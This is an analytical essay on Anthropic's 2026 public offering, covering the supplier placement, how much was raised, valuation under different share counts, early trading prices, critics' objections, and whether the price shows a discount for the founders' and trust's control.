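| Broadcom | $1 billion | 12 million | leased computing equipment |
| Micron | $1 billion | 12 million | memory chips, used in AI hardware |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | 12 million | cloud computing |
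| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6 million | chip manufacturing, through its parent |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) explains that each company was responsible only for its own commitment. The companies agreed to invest fixed sums at the public offering price, so the higher price got them fewer shares. The placement could close only if the public offering did, but the offering could have gone ahead without it.

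*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports two further terms from the final prospectus. Anthropic's stockholders had to approve the placement, and they did so before the sale. The suppliers did not sign a lock-up, the usual promise by existing holders not to sell for a set period after a listing. The shares are still "restricted securities," so the law limits how soon their owners can resell them to the public.

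Investors had already promised much of the $26 billion. Zinner calculates that Google and AMD contributed $12.5 billion under earlier conditional agreements, and that Anthropic's future funding from them fell by the same amount. AMD, for instance, had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and the $2.5 billion it invested in the placement counts toward that. Cape Fear Advisors suspect that Nvidia's $10 billion likewise fulfils the investment it agreed to in 2025. If they are right, at most $3.5 billion of the placement was new.

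Anthropic still gained something by taking the money early. It no longer has to meet conditions to receive the $12.5 billion, so a board that wanted to delay a model would risk a little less funding.

### How much Anthropic raised

Reports of the proceeds range from $68 billion to nearly $120 billion because they count different numbers of shares. The lowest figure comes from some early stories that multiplied the new price by the original 825 million shares, the number still on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before pricing. Anthropic sold 980 million shares, and its banks used their option to buy another 147 million.

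| What the figure includes | Shares | Value at $83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public offering as first planned | 825 million | $68.5 billion |
| Public offering as enlarged on 18 November | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| The same, with the banks' extra shares | 1,127 million | $93.5 billion |
| The same, with the suppliers' placement | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

Anthropic confirmed the last two totals when the sale closed on 20 November. The company kept about $117 billion of the $119.5 billion after the co-founders' $2 billion and the banks' fees were deducted. Google and AMD had already promised some of that money, so the sale added around $105 billion to the funding Anthropic could expect.

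The offering was the largest on record, with or without the extra shares that the underwriting banks can buy. SpaceX, which held the previous record, raised $75 billion in June, or $86.2 billion including those extra shares.

### How much the company was worth

The valuations differ for a similar reason, but the price varies as well as the number of shares. Cape Fear Advisors take three share counts from the final prospectus. The smallest, 12.37 billion, is the number outstanding for accounting purposes. The second, 13.22 billion, adds the Public Benefit Fund's shares, which legally exist but belong to an Anthropic subsidiary. The largest, 18.14 billion, is the "fully diluted" count, which also includes stock that Anthropic expects to issue later, such as shares for employees and about 1.55 billion for Amazon's remaining convertible notes. None includes the banks' extra 147 million shares,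 which add about 1%.

| Shares counted | At the $83 offering price | At the first day's close, $97.17 | At the first day's high, about $115 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.37 billion | $1.03 trillion | $1.20 trillion | $1.42 trillion |
| 13.22 billion | $1.10 trillion | $1.28 trillion | $1.52 trillion |
| 18.14 billion | $1.51 trillion | $1.76 trillion | $2.09 trillion |

Most published figures fit this table. Google Finance showed a market value of $1.27 trillion at midday on 19 November, at a price of $96, so it must have used the middle count. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) says the first day's high briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, which is true only on the widest count. The *Financial Times* figure of $1.49 trillion, which Dina cites, is almost exactly the value on the widest count without the 155 million shares that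 Anthropic added on pricing night.

The fully diluted share count is suitable for comparing the offering with the private rounds. Judging from the conversion prices of Amazon's notes, each share from the Series H of May 2026 became ten of the shares sold in November. The Series H price of $589.01 is therefore equivalent to about $58.90 per new share, and the $965 billion valuation implies about 16.4 billion new shares, far more than were outstanding. On this basis, the offering price was 41% above what the last private investors had paid less than six months earlier.

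### The first weeks of trading

The stock opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offering price, and fell to around $97 within half an hour. It closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price, while the Nasdaq Composite index lost 2.3% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Anyone who bought at the opening price had lost about 13% by the close.

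| Date | Price | |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November | $83.00 | offering price |
| 19 November | $97.17 | close, after opening at $111.50 |
| 20 November | $88.91 | close |
| 24 November | $81.91 | close, after a low of $75.61 |
| Week of 23 November | $73.85 | lowest price |
| 30 November | $106.45 | first close above $100 |
| 3 December | $123.18 | highest price so far |

On 23 November, AI infrastructure stocks surged on Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive, but Anthropic's stock fell. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, suggested that details in the prospectus about governance and the supply of shares might explain why. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, reported that the stock closed below its offering price on 24 November.

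Governance is a weak explanation for that fall. Investors had known about the founders' 50.1% vote and the trust's four directors since 26 October at the latest, and they still bid the stock up on its first day. The rules were also the same a week later, when the price rose 15.9% in one session. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) connects the rebound with a debate about Anthropic's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development. By 3 December, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported the new high, the stock was two-thirds above its lowest point.

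The supply of shares probably matters more. The public offering was only about 8% of the outstanding stock, so a modest change in demand can move the price a lot. Employees and early investors will be able to sell as lock-ups expire. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) lists those expirations and insider sales among the factors that could decide whether the price holds.

The trust still had four trustees and one vacancy when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Zinner adds that trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit.

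### Objections and replies

The SOC Investment Group works with union-sponsored pension funds and campaigns on matters such as labour rights and executive pay. In September it urged Anthropic to delay the offering, citing safety, according to *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*, an Investing.com story. It also asked the lead banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, to postpone. The banks had little reason to agree, since they and 20 others were about to share more than $600 million in fees. On 10 November, the day Anthropic announced its price range, the group urged prospective investors in a public letter to be cautious.

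The SOC campaign suggests that some stockholders want care, though the usual picture is that stockholders want speed and the trust wants care. A pension fund that owns shares in most listed companies could lose far more from an AI disaster than it would gain from its Anthropic shares, so it has a financial reason to want a careful board at Anthropic. Under the new structure, such a fund can write letters and vote its Class A shares, but it can't outvote the founders. If it owns enough stock, it can also sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, though directors have strong legal protection.

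Large pension funds have also objected to unequal voting rights in general. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include many American public pension funds, has long asked companies that list with unequal voting rights to phase them out within seven years. Anthropic's Class F share has no such time limit.

Other critics worried about money. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, argued that workers, small investors and retirees would bear the losses when Anthropic's bills came due. He pointed to nearly $900 billion of spending commitments, most stretching into the 2030s, and to unaudited 2026 results. He also thought circular deals between AI companies made their finances hard for outsiders to judge.

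The near-term commitments look manageable. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, and the sale alone raised $117 billion. Scherer's concern is more serious for later years, because all the proceeds would cover only about 13% of the total commitments. Anthropic has to pay the rest from future revenue or by raising more money.

Scherer was asking the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, to do more than it usually does. The commission mainly checks whether a company has disclosed what investors need to know, and lets them decide whether the stock is a good buy. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard statement that no regulator has approved or disapproved of the shares. The complaint about unclear finances was therefore a better reason for the commission to act than the size of the commitments, which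 Anthropic had disclosed. The commission let the sale proceed on 18 November.

In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned Dario Amodei that the offering could bring volatility into the financial system. Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 2027, so Anthropic's new stockholders may also face a less friendly legislature.

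Those who welcomed the sale talked mainly about AI's prospects, as the lead investors in the private rounds had. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at TECHnalysis Research, called it "a critical step in reassuring the market about the potential for AI," but only a beginning. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI plans to list in 2027, said that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Neither man mentioned who controls Anthropic in the comments Stan reports.

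The Associated Press reported that shareholders generally do not prefer public benefit corporations, which suggests that few investors welcome the separation of profit from control. They could have a reason to welcome it, because a serious accident with an AI model might drive away Anthropic's customers or bring on harsh regulation, and a board that stockholders can't hurry may be less likely to cause such an accident.

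### Whether the price shows a discount for weak votes

If investors dislike having so little control, they should pay less for the stock. The offering produced several possible measures of this discount, all flawed.

Anthropic sold voting and non-voting shares on the same day for the same price because the suppliers had agreed in advance to pay the public price. Class N shares also generally gain votes when their owners sell them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the equal prices don't show that a Class A vote is worthless. Even investors who care a great deal about control would pay very little for that vote, though, because it can't defeat the founders. Alphabet's voting and non-voting shares, which both trade publicly, usually cost about the same for a similar reason. The more important discount is the extra amount that buyers would have paid for a company whose board they could replace. Neither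 class of Anthropic stock offers that power, so comparing their prices can't measure the discount.

The first-day rise doesn't show whether the governance structure affected the price either, because the offering price and the closing price were for the same stock under the same rules. If the structure lowered both by 10%, the stock would otherwise have been offered at $92.22 and closed at $107.97, the same 17% gain. The rise suggests that Anthropic could have charged more. If it had sold all its shares at the closing price, it would have raised another $15.6 billion. A comment in CBS News's story attributes the jump and the volatility to the company's enormous potential and to "wildly different opinions" about its profitability.

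Over the summer, before they knew about the founders' share, investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion, though nobody had paid a price based on that figure. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. By the time of pricing, the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 13% from its October peak, and the same fall would have cut $2 trillion to $1.74 trillion. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's growth had also slowed in the third quarter. For these reasons, it would be a mistake to attribute the $500 billion difference to governance.

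The Series H is a firmer starting point because investors actually paid that price. They valued Anthropic at about 21 times its annualised revenue in May. The offering price was about 19 times the October figure on a fully diluted basis. The founders' new power could explain the lower multiple, but the multiple had also fallen in each of the previous two rounds, before anyone reported plans for a Class F share, and AI stocks in general were falling in November.

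Anthropic's growth could easily hide a discount for its governance. The company reported more than 12 times as much revenue for the third quarter as a year earlier, and when revenue grows that quickly, small changes in a forecast greatly change the estimated value of a share. The offering price was far above the base case of PitchBook's analyst, even though the founders had gained the control he warned about. Buyers were evidently more optimistic than he was, but they might have paid even more if they could have elected the board.

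Jay Ritter's figures on technology listings cover a longer period, in which companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks and those with one class have lagged. A discount on shares with fewer votes could itself produce this pattern, so the returns don't show that investors have no reason to demand one. If buyers pay $90 for a share that would be worth $100 with full votes, and the company does as well as any other, they earn a higher return because they paid less. An average can't separate this effect from the fact that founders of outstanding companies are better able to insist on extra votes. The typical company with several share classes also differs from Anthropic, because its founders keep their votes by holding a lot of stock, and no outside trust elects most of its board.

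That last difference makes it especially hard to measure the effect of the trust alone, because buyers in November got the trust and the founders' share together. An investor might dislike the trust but feel reassured that the founders could check it, or dislike the founders' power but value the trust as a restraint, so the two effects could partly cancel out in the price.

It is also possible that there was little discount. Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 downplays both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Buyers who got that impression from it would have expected the trust to cost them very little. Demand was also high enough, as in the private rounds, for Anthropic to fill the offering with the buyers who minded the structure least.

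A better test would be a surprise that affected only the company's governance, such as news that the trust's directors had blocked a profitable release. Investors could then compare the share price just before and just after the news. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because investors would also learn something about the model's safety from the same news.
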